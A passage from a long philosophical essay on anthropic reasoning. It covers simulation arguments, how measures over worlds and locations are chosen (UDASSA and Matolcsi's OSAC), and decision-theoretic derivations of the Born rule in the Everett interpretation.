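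If N is 10³⁰ times E, the far future would be 10³¹ times as important without simulations. With them, the ratio is

(10³⁰ × 10⁴ × 10⁻³) / (1 + 10⁻⁶ × 10³⁰) ≈ 10⁷

The far future still outweighs the near term by a factor of ten million, but accounting for simulations has reduced that ratio by a factor of 10²⁴. A larger N would hardly change the result, because a civilisation with more computing power would run proportionally more simulations of planets like ours.

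Once N is this large, the ratio is close to T × D / F, so short-term work takes priority only if T × D is smaller than F. With Tomasik's estimates, T × D is 10 and F, a fraction, cannot exceed 1, so no number of simulations could reverse the result. But if future experiences were no more intense than ours (T = 1) and simulations of our period made up 1% of the total (F = 0.01), the ratio would be 0.1 and the lawns would take priority. Tomasik regards his inputs as rough guesses and does not think they settle the matter.

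In this example, a decision to help the far future has nearly all its influence in base reality, while a decision to replace a lawn has nearly all its influence in simulations, because there are about 10²⁴ simulated planets for every real one. Someone who always acted as if in base reality would get the first decision right but greatly undervalue the second. Matolcsi mostly avoids this problem because the simulations he worries about are solipsist, a kind that contains nobody else to help and that Tomasik's F excludes.

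Tomasik does the calculation in two ways. First, he uses SSA to find the probability of being on the real planet, about 10⁻²⁴, and multiplies the value of far-future work by it. Second, he follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and adds up the effects of all his copies. Both methods give the same ratio, because the first divides both sides by the number of copies.

The methods give different answers if the number of simulations is uncertain. Suppose there is a 1% chance that F is 10⁻⁶ and a 99% chance that nobody runs such simulations. Someone who uses SSA is about 99% confident of being on a real planet, and concludes that the far future is still about 10³¹ times as important. Someone who adds up all the copies expects 0.01 × 10²⁴, or 10²², simulated planets for each real one, and gets a ratio of about 10⁹. Someone who uses SIA and considers only one copy's effects also gets 10⁹,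 as expected from the match between SIA and causal reasoning. Tomasik therefore says that his argument works with only a modest probability of simulations, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%. But this also means that the case for short-term help depends mostly on a small chance of enormous numbers of simulations, much as the case against it depended on a small chance of a vast future.

Tomasik also uses this kind of dilution against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises to save a huge number of people, n, in return for $5. A universe large enough for the promise to be true will also contain many people who hear false promises like it, in numbers roughly proportional to n. Building on suggestions by Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, Tomasik concludes that the chance that the stranger can save n people is about k/n for some constant k. The expected number saved is then about k, however large n is.

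### When the shares are close

Wei Dai once advised readers to act mostly as if they were in base reality. Some fifteen years later, Dai observed that this view seemed to have become the conventional wisdom on LessWrong, but by then Dai considered influence through simulations about as important as influence through base reality.

Dai gave four reasons. First, there are probably universes with vastly more computing power than ours, and these would run more simulations. Second, simulators may have many motives besides curiosity about their ancestors, such as entertainment, altruism, collecting philosophical ideas, or acausal trade, in which civilisations that cannot communicate benefit each other by predicting what the other would do. Third, Dai had been lucky in life in ways that seemed more likely in a simulation. Fourth, humanity seemed to be heading into the age of AI without its leaders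 paying attention to the important philosophical and strategic questions, which made base reality less promising to influence.

The first two reasons bear on the limit that simulations can't use more resources than the world that runs them. That limit doesn't cover simulations in other, much richer universes. And if simulators learn from what they see, or make trades based on it, a simulated decision can have large effects outside the simulation. In the example with a million simulated copies, the simulations would have half of the influence if there were a thousand times as many of them with a thousand times the stakes.

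UDT can account for Dai's good luck without updating, even though the luck looks like evidence about location, which an updateless agent is not supposed to need. If lucky lives are more common in simulations, simulated copies make up a larger share of those who consult the policy's entry for "my life has been lucky", so the agent should give more weight to what simulated copies can affect when choosing that entry.

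When a reader asked about the richer universes, Dai agreed that they are very difficult to reason about and called the estimate a best guess. In practice, the change has mostly led Dai to write for possible simulators as well, hoping they will find the ideas useful even if people here ignore them.

Equal shares need not change what someone does, since both kinds of location may favour the same action. Matolcsi also thinks a fair amount of his influence comes from large simulations whose results the simulators take seriously. But the way to impress those simulators is to avoid extinction, keep control of the future and show that humanity would be worth trading with. He would want the first two in base reality anyway. He expects simulations to become central to humanity's decisions once the dangerous period is over. Until then, he recommends taking extra care not to destroy other species and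 cultures.

The shares also depend on what an agent values. An agent that cares mainly about not telling lies will count how many of its copies lie, regardless of the consequences, so the million simulated copies together will matter far more than the one in base reality. A compromise would be to multiply the number of copies by the square root of what each can affect. The base copy would then have a weight of 10⁶ (the square root of 10¹²), the same as the simulated copies combined.

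This weighting is harder to apply to selfish preferences. Suppose a man can spend his savings on a feast tonight or keep them for his old age. He has a million copies in simulations that will end at midnight and one copy in base reality. Each copy would get 1 unit of pleasure from the feast, while keeping the savings is worth 1,000 units to the real copy and nothing to the others. If he cares equally about all his copies, the feast is better, by 1,000,001 units to 1,000. If he cares only about "this one", he needs to know which copy he is, and the sum over copies does not include that information.

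Matolcsi admits he has no good answers for selfish people. He thinks some forms of selfishness are still coherent, and compares them to an extreme nationalism in which you care about other beings according to how similar they are to you. Copies and future versions of yourself come first, then similar friends, then compatriots and so on. But he thinks it is incoherent to care about "this me" and not the other copies. His best guess is that a selfish person should help humanity keep control of its future, negotiate a share of the resulting wealth, and perhaps spend some of it on happy simulations of their early life. He regrets that warmer kinds of concern, which fall short of caring impartially about the whole long-term future, also become somewhat incoherent.

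### Letting the stakes set the odds

Matolcsi says he gives a decent probability to seeing a message in the sky, but he avoids saying he expects to see it, because that possibility is such a small term in his calculation of value. One reader liked the essay and said that thinking in terms of expected value seemed useful, but did not expect to see anything supernatural, and would not expect to even as a much more important historical figure. The reader was still puzzled because the essay had not explained this lack of expectation.

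The reader has a point, because low stakes don't make the message less likely to appear. On Matolcsi's own account, many versions of him may see it. We can't test this by noting that he later answered comments on the essay, because one version of him would have done so whether or not the others saw a message first. Ngo admitted that his own view had a similar gap, since it did not fully explain why subjective anticipation feels so real.

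On another occasion, Ngo tried to derive what we should expect to experience from how much is at stake. He had noticed that Armstrong's theory seems to tell us to act as if we will find ourselves in unusually important places, and that we do appear to live at an unusually important time. He found this coincidence suspicious. Dai doubted that the theory says this and preferred to leave anticipation out, but agreed that having no explanation of why we are who and where we are was unsatisfying.

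Ngo proposed an idea that he called speculative and quite possibly nonsense. Suppose two copies, A and B, both get the same bet on whether they are A. The usual method is to give each copy a measure, work out how much an extra dollar is worth to each (its marginal utility), and maximise the weighted sum. Ngo suggested that a copy could instead set its probability of being A or B in proportion to the marginal utility of money for each, then maximise expected dollars. In the meals example, each copy would be 10/11 confident of being where a dollar buys ten meals. This avoids counting the stakes twice, because the second step uses dollars rather than their value. It also "predicts" that we will find ourselves where money can do a great deal of good, as Ngo thinks we do.

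Dai objected that the probability would then vary with the kind of bet. Suppose an extra hour is worth ten times as much to B as to A, while an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to A as to B. Someone who was 10/11 confident of being A when offered dollars would become 10/11 confident of being B when offered hours. It is also unclear what the person should believe while thinking about philosophy, when no bet is offered.

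In reply, Ngo pointed out that self-locating probabilities already depend on what one observes. If blue carpets are twice as common in A's world, seeing one is evidence of being A, and he suggested that hearing that a bet is in money rather than time might work the same way. But a blue carpet is evidence because A is more likely than B to see one. Both copies hear the same offer of a bet, so hearing it gives neither of them evidence of being A. Ngo did not claim to have a justification for his proposal, which he offered as the only way he could see to reconcile anticipation with UDT.

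Dai thought the proposal was incomplete even for that purpose. Anticipation includes what I should expect to see next, given what I see now, and a rule based on marginal utility determines at most which copy I should have expected to be in the first place. A woman who has just seen a blue carpet can't use it to decide whether to expect a blue carpet in the next room.

At the time, Dai used UDT to make decisions and UDASSA to explain why we find ourselves at this moment in history. UDASSA weights each moment by the length of the shortest program that specifies its universe and its place there. Under UDASSA, our position may not be very surprising, because this looks like a period that many civilisations would want to simulate. But expectations from UDASSA played no part in Dai's decisions, and Dai was still confused about what we should expect to see next.

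## Where the weights come from

An influence share is a measure multiplied by the stakes, so calculating one requires first deciding how much measure each location has. The examples so far mostly gave every copy the same measure. That works for a million and one copies, but not for infinitely many. If infinitely many locations have equal weights, the total is zero when each weight is zero and infinite otherwise, so some locations must count for more than others.

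In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai raises a difficulty for each of four interpretations of these weights. First, a weight might be a belief about which single possible world is real. It then seems arbitrary that this world is the real one, and very lucky that it contains life, since most possible worlds don't. We also can't say how probable each world was, because we know nothing about the process that picked the real one. Second, all possible worlds might be real, and the weight might be a belief about which one I am in. Before I have observed anything, I have no reason to favour any of them, yet I can't weight them all equally. Third, the weight might be how real each world is, which proponents sometimes call "reality fluid". These degrees of reality look just as arbitrary, and we have no information about what sets them. Fourth, the weight might be how much I care about each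 world. It is still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This interpretation does add another hard problem about values, which may never be solved.

These difficulties all arise because the starting weights are supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The best-known proposal, the universal distribution, favours worlds that short programs can produce, much as Müller's theory does for self states. But a program's length depends on the computer, and Dai asks where the information about which computer to use came from. One possible answer is that evolution built useful expectations into our genes. Dai replies that we can trust those expectations only to the extent that evolution worked like a Bayesian learning from evidence, and a Bayesian also needs a prior.

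### Measuring worlds and the places in them

UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") applies the universal distribution to locations as well as worlds. Dai came up with the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later rejected it. The realist version starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists. Nobody can draw at random from an infinite set with equal chances, so *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* weights the draw by simplicity, which means that simpler objects "exist more".

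Suppose a universe's laws and initial conditions take n bits to write down. At most 2ⁿ universes have descriptions of that length. If each has a weight of 4⁻ⁿ, their combined weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the total over all lengths is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

This is still not enough for making decisions, because a short program can produce an enormous universe. For all we know there is, for every n, an n-bit universe with 8ⁿ planets. The weighted number of planets in that universe is 4⁻ⁿ × 8ⁿ = 2ⁿ, which grows without limit. Taking an umbrella would then do infinite good to the versions of you who get rained on and infinite harm to the versions who carry it around in the sun, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. UDASSA therefore also divides each universe's weight among the places and moments inside it. If it takes k more bits to pick out a location in a universe,

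m(location) = 4⁻ⁿ × 4⁻ᵏ

By the same sum as before, all the locations in a universe together have at most the weight of that universe, so the grand total is at most 1. (Other versions use other numbers in place of 4.)

A finite total measure gives another defence against Pascal's mugging. If situations like yours have 10⁻³⁰ of the total, the mugger can affect at most 10³⁰ times that much, however many people the mugger claims to affect.

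UDASSA also seems to deal with Boltzmann brains. In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Nevin Climenhaga objects that most observers in Tegmark's multiverse would be brains of this kind, because chance can produce one even in a universe where life could never evolve. If our own universe ends in random motion that lasts forever, it too will contain infinitely many of them and only finitely many ordinary brains. But UDASSA gives a brain less weight the more bits it takes to describe its location. Matolcsi argues that atoms would take so long to fall into the shape of your brain by accident that the date would have about as many digits as the brain has atoms, roughly 10²⁶. A location that takes so many bits to describe has practically no weight, and even all such locations together have practically none.

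A reader called Kaarel found a shorter way to pick out a Boltzmann copy of you, which is to describe where the ordinary you is and then add "find the first thing like this in the random motion at the end". The addition is the same length however distant the copy is, so the copy gets a fixed fraction of your weight. Matolcsi accepted the correction and suggested a fraction of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. He thinks we can still ignore Boltzmann brains when we make decisions, since nobody can do much for them. This solution is weaker because it relies partly on low stakes rather than on low measure alone. The fraction also depends on the computer. Someone pointed out in a further comment that some computers would make the Boltzmann copy easier to describe than the original, and that no amount of further observation would change this.

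UDASSA can also give identical people very different weights. Joe Carlsmith imagines people in identical numbered rooms, and supposes that the shortest way to pick one out is to write the room number in binary. In the version he uses, each extra bit divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, three digits longer than room 1, so its occupant has 1/27 of the weight. Suppose you will wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, which is 10 in binary, and remember nothing in between. Under these weights, you should be 75% confident each time you wake that you are in room 1. Each time, you are offered a deal that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. Its expected value is 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70 = $5, so you accept both times and lose $40 overall.

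Carlsmith finds the numbers no more attractive as degrees of caring. Someone who gave the occupant of room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the occupant of room 100 would be ignoring that both people are equally real. He also doubts that room numbers would provide the shortest descriptions. But nobody knows what would, so, he complains, we can't work out what UDASSA implies even in toy cases.

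Matolcsi has a good answer to a problem about randomness. The laws of physics might contain a constant whose digits follow no pattern. No finite program could write it out, so on the version above we should be sure that some short program generates the digits after all. The apparently random results of quantum measurements raise the same problem. He solves it by giving weight to simple probability distributions instead of simple points. "Pick any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely" is a short instruction, although hardly any of the numbers it covers have a short description.

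This also changes the treatment of Boltzmann brains, observers formed by random motion. Some simple distributions over moments extend so far into the future that almost all the observers in them are Boltzmann brains, while others end before such brains start to form. Nearly all Boltzmann brains experience only noise, so someone who sees an orderly room can affect a fair amount of the weight in the shorter distributions but almost none in the longer ones.

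### Obelisks and summoned worlds

If short descriptions confer measure, people can gain measure by making themselves easy to describe. Matolcsi imagines a civilisation that shares a vast universe with many others and builds the biggest golden obelisk. "The place with the biggest obelisk" is a short description, so a party held around it would have a lot of measure. Every other civilisation has the same reason to build, so they may all end up spending their resources on obelisks. The race might do some good at first by drawing measure away from lifeless rock, but after that one civilisation's gain is another's loss. Agreements could slow the race, though some civilisations would break them. Matolcsi means the obelisk as a joke, but expects that believers in UDASSA really would race to do something about equally silly, such as calculating very late digits of pi.

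In another of his examples, people live in a universe with simple laws where usable energy will eventually run out. They write a program for a better universe that lasts forever, and they put copies of their own minds into it. The program is extremely long, so the better universe has almost no measure. They then cover the galaxies with printed copies of the program. The better universe now has a short description, as the universe specified by the most common text in the original one. This makes its inhabitants far more real, although nobody has run the program.

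A reader asked whether it would help to penalise worlds for the time they take to compute, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed. Matolcsi thinks it wouldn't, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the time. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have about a one-bit advantage over us, which a big enough obelisk would easily outweigh.

The printing trick is hardest to accept if measure is a fact about what exists, because it would be very odd for a printing press to make a distant universe more real. Someone who thinks measure is how much they care can refuse to care about printed programs, but must then give up the formula.

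### From how real to how much I care

Matolcsi has a more basic reason to doubt that reality fluid exists. If the far side of his room had hardly any, he could walk over there without noticing. Even someone who believed in the fluid could choose to care only about worlds with a teapot in the asteroid belt. Matolcsi would find this silly and recommend more reflection, but he could not prove the person wrong. If people may decide for themselves which worlds matter, he sees no need for the fluid.

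Scott Garrabrant believes that no mathematical structure exists more than another, but he cares more about the simple ones. He therefore makes the same decisions as someone who thinks that the simple ones exist more. His *Preferences without Existence* (2014), which is mostly a dialogue, illustrates this kind of caring. One speaker describes creatures that have evolved in a simulation with very simple rules and may be about to destroy themselves, and the other hopes they survive. The second speaker keeps hoping after learning that the project has been cancelled, because the hope concerns what follows from the rules, whether or not a computer works it out. The hope weakens only when the rules turn out to take millions of bits to write down.

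Giving simpler worlds more weight looks unfair to people born in complicated ones. If each bit halves the weight, 20 extra bits make a world count for about a millionth as much. Garrabrant answers that he is trying to treat everyone equally. He considers all infinite strings of zeros and ones and treats each as a program for a universe. If a program has n bits, the computer reads only those bits, so every string that begins with them produces the same universe. These strings are a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the total. Someone who cares equally about all the strings will therefore care more about simple universes. This is a sensible meaning for "equally" when there are infinitely many worlds, though it depends on the choice of computer.

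Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, accepts much of this but doubts that anyone's concern falls off so steeply as worlds get more complex. Suppose a bell rings and a voice tells everyone on Earth that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally. A world that contains this event takes many more bits to specify than one that doesn't, so it hardly counts on Garrabrant's measure. To Benya, a simple world with one odd event still seems fairly simple and matters only somewhat less. Benya therefore proposes to act as if existence might be important until something like the voice occurs. This policy takes account of existence in case it is important, and if the voice is right, most of what Benya values is still available after it speaks.

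In reply to Benya, Dai warned against treating simplicity as the standard for what people should care about. The universal distribution was originally attractive because it is never too far from the right prior, as long as that prior is computable, so its predictions converge on the right ones as evidence comes in. Human brains contain limited information, so no human pattern of caring can be too far from the universal distribution either. Dai suggested that this is why an agent that cares according to the universal distribution looks fairly reasonable to us, even though its values may be wrong from our point of view.

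### Many distributions with a ceiling on each

Matolcsi's *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* proposes "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care" (OSAC), which doesn't rely on a single formula. An agent cares about many distributions over worlds and moments, and each distribution's weight is the most value the agent can get from it. For example, if a distribution covering all of space and time had a weight of 2%, an agent that filled all of it with joy would achieve 2% of everything it wanted. Raising the joyful part from 0.2% to 0.3% would add 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. If astronomers discovered a hundred times as many stars, the maximum would still be 2%. These limits also block Pascal's wager, because a religion with a weight of one in 20,000 can't gain more influence by promising infinite rewards.

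Matolcsi usually gives broad distributions more weight than narrow ones. If a distribution divides into two parts, the parts should together weigh less than the whole. He adds a "no shenanigans" clause, which he doesn't define exactly, so that nobody gains measure from obelisks or printed programs. His weights are only a guess at what he would settle on after long reflection, and he regards his present moral views in the same way. He thinks it is cheating to commit to mathematical simplicity at the start, because people find it appealing only after seeing how well simple laws describe this world. If a voice from a burning bush gave him a great explanation of why this was the most just and merciful world, he would not want to answer that he had already picked his prior.

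Matolcsi's main worked example concerns fine-tuning, the idea that life is possible only if the constants of nature fall within a narrow range. Physicists have two theories that they find equally plausible. On both, there are a million equally real worlds, one for each value of a constant from 1 to 1,000,000. All of these worlds can support life on theory A, but only one can on theory B, which doesn't specify which one. The physicists then measure the constant in their own world and get 343,551. SIA gives B a probability of about one in a million, because B has a millionth as many observers as A. Matolcsi thinks this is too harsh, since even strong evidence for a narrow range could then fail to persuade anyone.

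Suppose the distribution over all the worlds of both theories has a weight of 1, and a separate distribution over each theory's worlds has a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that each of these three distributions has a version that covers only worlds with life and has half the weight. These weights reproduce Matolcsi's result. The last two columns show how much weight the physicists, and everyone who decides as they do, can affect under each theory.

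| Distribution | Weight | Affected if A is true | Affected if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds of both theories | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| All worlds of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All worlds of B | 0.1 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Worlds with life, both theories | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Worlds with life, A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Worlds with life, B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

B's share of the influence is 0.05/1.2, or about 4.2%. But Matolcsi thinks living things probably can't affect a noticeable part of all possible worlds on either theory. In that case only the last three rows matter, and B's share rises to 0.05/0.6, or about 8.3%. He would bet on B at those odds. So a theory on which we are lucky to exist needs extra evidence, but not an overwhelming amount.

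Suppose B had named 343,551 in advance. SIA gives B a probability of 50%, because each theory has one inhabited world with that constant. This seems wrong after such an impressive prediction. Under OSAC, people who measured other values are no longer in the physicists' position, because their measurements did not match B's prediction. The physicists' choice therefore affects only about a millionth of each distribution that covers many worlds, but all of B's single inhabited world. With the weights in the table, the odds favour B by more than 40,000 to 1.

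SSA would give B a probability of 50% in the first case and odds of a million to one in the second, so OSAC's answers fall between those of SIA and SSA. SIA's answer corresponds to taking a total and SSA's to taking an average, as with Armstrong's coupon buyers. In the distributions that combine the theories, A's million living worlds far outweigh B's one, as they would in a total. The separate distribution for life under B is an average over that one world, so the number of worlds in A doesn't affect it.

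### Choosing weights to fit the answer

The obvious worry is that an agent free to choose its weights can get any answer it likes. In the fine-tuning example, let w be the weight that each theory's own distribution gets, in place of 0.1. If only worlds with life matter, B's share is

(w/2) / (1/2 + w/2 + w/2) = w / (1 + 2w)

B's share is about 1% when w is 0.01 and 8.3% when w is 0.1. The rule that the parts must weigh less than the whole keeps w below 0.5, and so keeps B's share below 25%. OSAC therefore excludes some answers but allows a wide range of others. The choice of w also depends on a judgment about which differences are fundamental. Matolcsi is willing to give rival theories of physics their own distributions, but not the two outcomes of a coin toss.

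A second example makes the worry more serious. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world, and technical faults delayed it twice. Suppose a fault prevents the collider from starting in only one quantum branch out of a hundred, and theory B is that the collider is deadly. If B is true, only people in that branch survive an attempt to start it. Matolcsi doesn't consider a fault strong evidence for B, although the case looks very like the one where B named the constant in advance. He argues that if B is true, most people with a future are in branches where nobody built the collider, so the branch with the fault makes up only about 1% of the living worlds under B, just as it does under A. A distribution restricted to worlds where B is true and people build the collider would change the answer, but he finds it unnatural and gives it very little weight. He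 would start to reconsider only after a run of faults with a probability of around one in a billion. These conclusions are sensible, but he may have reached them first and chosen the weights to match.

Matolcsi shares the suspicion. He replies that a philosophical framework should be able to accommodate our intuitions to some extent, and that he had no answer to some of his examples until he worked through them. He would also like other people to apply OSAC to problems he hasn't discussed, and expects those who think deeply enough to reach similar conclusions. Such agreement would be better evidence than his own satisfaction with the results, although people with similar intuitions might agree under almost any framework.

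Matolcsi could also point out that weights chosen for one problem have consequences for others. To handle fine-tuning, he needs distributions that average only over worlds with life. These distributions also imply that someone who cares only about reducing suffering should want humanity to fill space with contented people, because that would lower the average amount of suffering, even though it would not help anyone who is suffering elsewhere. He calls this OSAC's weirdest conclusion and the one he is least comfortable with. He could avoid it by dropping the distributions, but then he would lose his answer to the fine-tuning problem.

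Matolcsi originally included an application to the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe, but he no longer endorses his calculation and refers readers to a newer post. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), our arrival seems implausibly early unless evolution needed very few difficult steps and habitable planets don't last long. The paper's explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any species that finds it empty must have arrived early.

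### Whether a measure can be mistaken

A realist about measure will object that someone with absurd weights is making a mistake, not just expressing unusual tastes. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether a creationist and an atheist would differ only in taste if weights were preferences, and, if so, why one shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out as one would like. Dai replied that wishing doesn't make anything happen, and that people still need to reason well to get what they care about. Dai also asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would see that as a reason to spend all their money on lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, the commenter must already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this a good point. It applies to most people's weights, but it doesn't show that someone who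 did buy the tickets would be wrong about anything.

In the discussion of Benya's post, a reader, kokotajlod, argued that one could rescue almost any theory this way. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is big enough to contain every possible solar system, can claim to care most about their copies who live near teapots, and keep acting as if the teapot were there. Garrabrant conceded that there was no objective difference between this move and his own. He compared the weights to morality. From his point of view, killing really is bad and would still be bad if he changed his mind, and simple worlds really do matter more in the same way.

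kokotajlod also doubted that Garrabrant valued simplicity at all. If someone proved that there was an objective measure and that it favoured simple worlds, surely he would go back to valuing every world equally? Garrabrant answered that he would adopt the objective measure in place of his own, and would not count simplicity twice. This is a large concession, because a preference that would give way to a discovery is very much like a belief. Matolcsi does not make it. He would still regard the weights as a moral choice even if reality fluid turned out to exist.

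Realists need to explain what makes one measure correct. They face Dai's question about which computer to use, and none of them has a way to detect reality fluid. Their case is stronger for extreme priors. Someone with an anti-inductive prior expects things to happen because they have never happened before, and it is hard to regard this as just another way of caring about worlds. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Benya's post, suggested that evolution probably eliminated such minds, leaving minds like ours that favour simple explanations. This may well be why such people are so rare. But Nesov acknowledged that he relied on his own preference for simplicity in choosing this explanation over one that involved magic in a stranger world. So realists can't use the history of evolution to show an anti-inductive thinker that the prior is wrong, because someone with that prior would expect to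 succeed on learning that minds like theirs had always failed.

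## The argument that caring should follow the Born rule

An agent that has to weight every possible world finds little in the worlds themselves to base the weights on. Quantum mechanics looks like an easier case because its equations assign a number to each branch. Some physicists and philosophers argue that a rational agent who knows these numbers must care about the branches in exactly those proportions.

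Physicists describe a particle by its quantum state, which can combine several alternatives, each with a coefficient called an amplitude. Suppose a particle's spin combines "up", with amplitude √(1/3), and "down", with amplitude √(2/3). In the textbook account, measuring the spin makes the state collapse at random to one of the two. The Born rule gives the probability of each outcome as the squared size of its amplitude, which is 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down".

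In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed leaving out the collapse. The detector and the experimenter are also made of particles, so the same equations should apply to them. After the measurement, the state combines an experimenter who has seen "up" with an experimenter who has seen "down". Contact with the surrounding air and light quickly stops the two parts from interfering with each other, a process called decoherence. According to *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin, 2026), the modern version of the theory identifies branching with decoherence. A branch is then a pattern in the quantum state, so supporters say the theory adds nothing to the physics, although treating patterns as real worlds remains controversial.

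But it is then unclear what it means to say that "down" has a probability of 2/3. The experimenter can't be wondering which result will occur, because both will. Even if probability makes sense here, there seems to be one experimenter for each result, which suggests 1/2 rather than 2/3.

### One uncertain future or two certain ones

Alice knows all of this before she measures the spin, but the philosopher Simon Saunders thinks she should still feel uncertain. He argues that she shouldn't expect to see nothing, because she doesn't die by surviving twice, and that she can't expect to see both results, because nobody knows what it would be like to anticipate two incompatible results at once. He concludes that she should expect to become one of the two later Alices, without knowing which.

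Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, replies that there is nothing for Alice to be uncertain about. Like Parfit, Greaves thinks that surviving consists in having a successor with the right psychological and causal connections, and both later Alices have these connections to the earlier one. Alice will therefore see "up" and she will see "down", although neither later Alice will see both. To be uncertain, she would have to be ignorant of some fact, but there is no fact about which one of the later Alices is really her. Asking which result she alone will see is like asking exactly where an electron is when its state is spread over a region, since both questions falsely assume that there is a single answer. Each later Alice can wonder which branch she is in until she looks at the dial, but the earlier Alice can't, because she is not yet in either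 branch.

Alice still has decisions to make. Suppose that she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, the Alice who sees "up" will have to eat olives, which she hates, and the Alice who sees "down" will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Alice has the same reasons to care about both successors that anyone has to care about a single later self, but these reasons don't tell her how to weigh one successor against the other. Greaves therefore introduces a caring measure over the branches, and proposes that a rational agent cares about her successors in proportion to their squared amplitudes. If the chocolate is worth 1 and the olives −1, signing the form is worth

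2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

and Alice should sign. If she cared equally about both successors, she would be indifferent.

The physicist Lev Vaidman proposes a closely related principle, that people should care about each successor in proportion to that successor's "measure of existence", his name for the squared amplitude. Greaves finds the phrase somewhat appropriate, as long as it is taken to mean that there is less of the Alice who sees "up", and not that she is any less real.

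The caring measure lets Alice use ordinary decision theory without settling what to anticipate. Her many actual successors take the place of many possible ones. Greaves also conjectures that the measure explains how experiments can confirm quantum mechanics. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that Alice doesn't even have to survive, since people on their deathbeds make sensible choices about a future they won't see. If someone is deciding what will happen to a group of children and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, he doesn't have to start over and ask which child he will be. Price therefore thinks caring is a better basis than uncertainty for an Everettian decision theory, although he goes on to argue that it doesn't lead to the Born rule.

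### Deriving the weights from symmetry

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational agents have no choice about the weights. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed the argument into a rigorous proof. It begins with a particle for which "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes. One bet pays Alice 3 units on "up", and another pays her 3 on "down". Whichever bet she takes, the later Alices destroy every record of the spin and keep only the money, if they have any. Writing α for the amplitude of "up" and β for the amplitude of "down", the final states are

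Bet on "up": α × (paid) + β × (unpaid)

Bet on "down": β × (paid) + α × (unpaid)

When α and β are equal, these are the same state. Alice can't sensibly prefer a state of the world to itself, so she must value the two bets equally if the erasure follows. The later Alices don't mind the erasure, because they care about the money, not the spin. She should therefore value the bets equally without the erasure too, which means she cares equally about the two branches.

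People have long argued from symmetry that a die is equally likely to land on any of its faces. In a single world, though, something about the throw has to break the symmetry, because the die lands on only one face. Wallace observes that nothing has to break it in the Everett interpretation, where every face comes up in some branch.

Now take the original particle, with squared amplitudes of 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose that the Alice who sees "down" measures another particle, whose two results have equal amplitudes. This splits her branch into two, each with an amplitude of

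√(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3)

which is also the amplitude of the "up" branch. By the symmetry argument, each of the three branches gets a third of Alice's concern. But the extra measurement did not change anyone's winnings, so it can't have changed the value of the original bet. Alice must already have given "up" a weight of 1/3 and "down" a weight of 2/3. A bet that pays 3 on "up" and nothing on "down" is then worth 3 × 1/3 = 1, whereas someone who merely counted the two original branches would value it at 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

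With more splits, the same method covers any weights that are fractions, and fractions can approximate all other weights as closely as one likes. This last step works only if Alice's concern varies smoothly with the amplitudes, and critics have said that Deutsch's proof does not establish that it does. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds that this is not a real problem, because the proof also contains a hidden assumption that the weights are never negative, which helps to guarantee the smoothness.

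Wallace assumes that certain acts are always available, such as giving all of Alice's successors a reward, splitting a branch in any proportions, and erasing records. He then requires a rational agent's preferences to obey six axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of Alice | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Her preferences don't go round in circles. | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea |
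| Diachronic consistency | If all her successors would prefer one way of continuing, she prefers it now. | Caring more about successors who weigh more |
| Microstate indifference | She ignores physical details too fine to make any difference to her. | Caring about the exact position of one air molecule |
| Branching indifference | She doesn't mind a split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. | Counting branches and adding up their rewards |
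| State supervenience | She judges an act only by the physical state it produces, however anyone describes it. | Taking the weights from an imaginary quantum state |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the acts doesn't reverse a definite preference. | Refusing any weight, however small, on a terrible outcome |

Branching indifference is meant to rule out branch counting, but it can't do so without diachronic consistency. Suppose Alice takes the bet that pays 3 on "up" and values it by the average over branches, which is 1.5. If the winner then measures another particle, two of the three branches contain a winner and the average is 2. If the loser makes the measurement instead, the average is 1. Alice therefore wants the winner to make it, but the winner doesn't care, because all of her own successors will have 3 units either way. So an agent who averages over branches satisfies branching indifference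 but disagrees with her later selves. An agent who adds up the rewards agrees with her later selves, because the winner would also prefer two winners to one, but this preference violates branching indifference. Armstrong's coupon buyers also divided into those who averaged and those who added.

### Whether anyone can count branches

Caring about how many successors one has does not sound irrational, and many people want descendants. Wallace and Greaves claim that in quantum mechanics there is no such number, not that it is a bad thing to care about.

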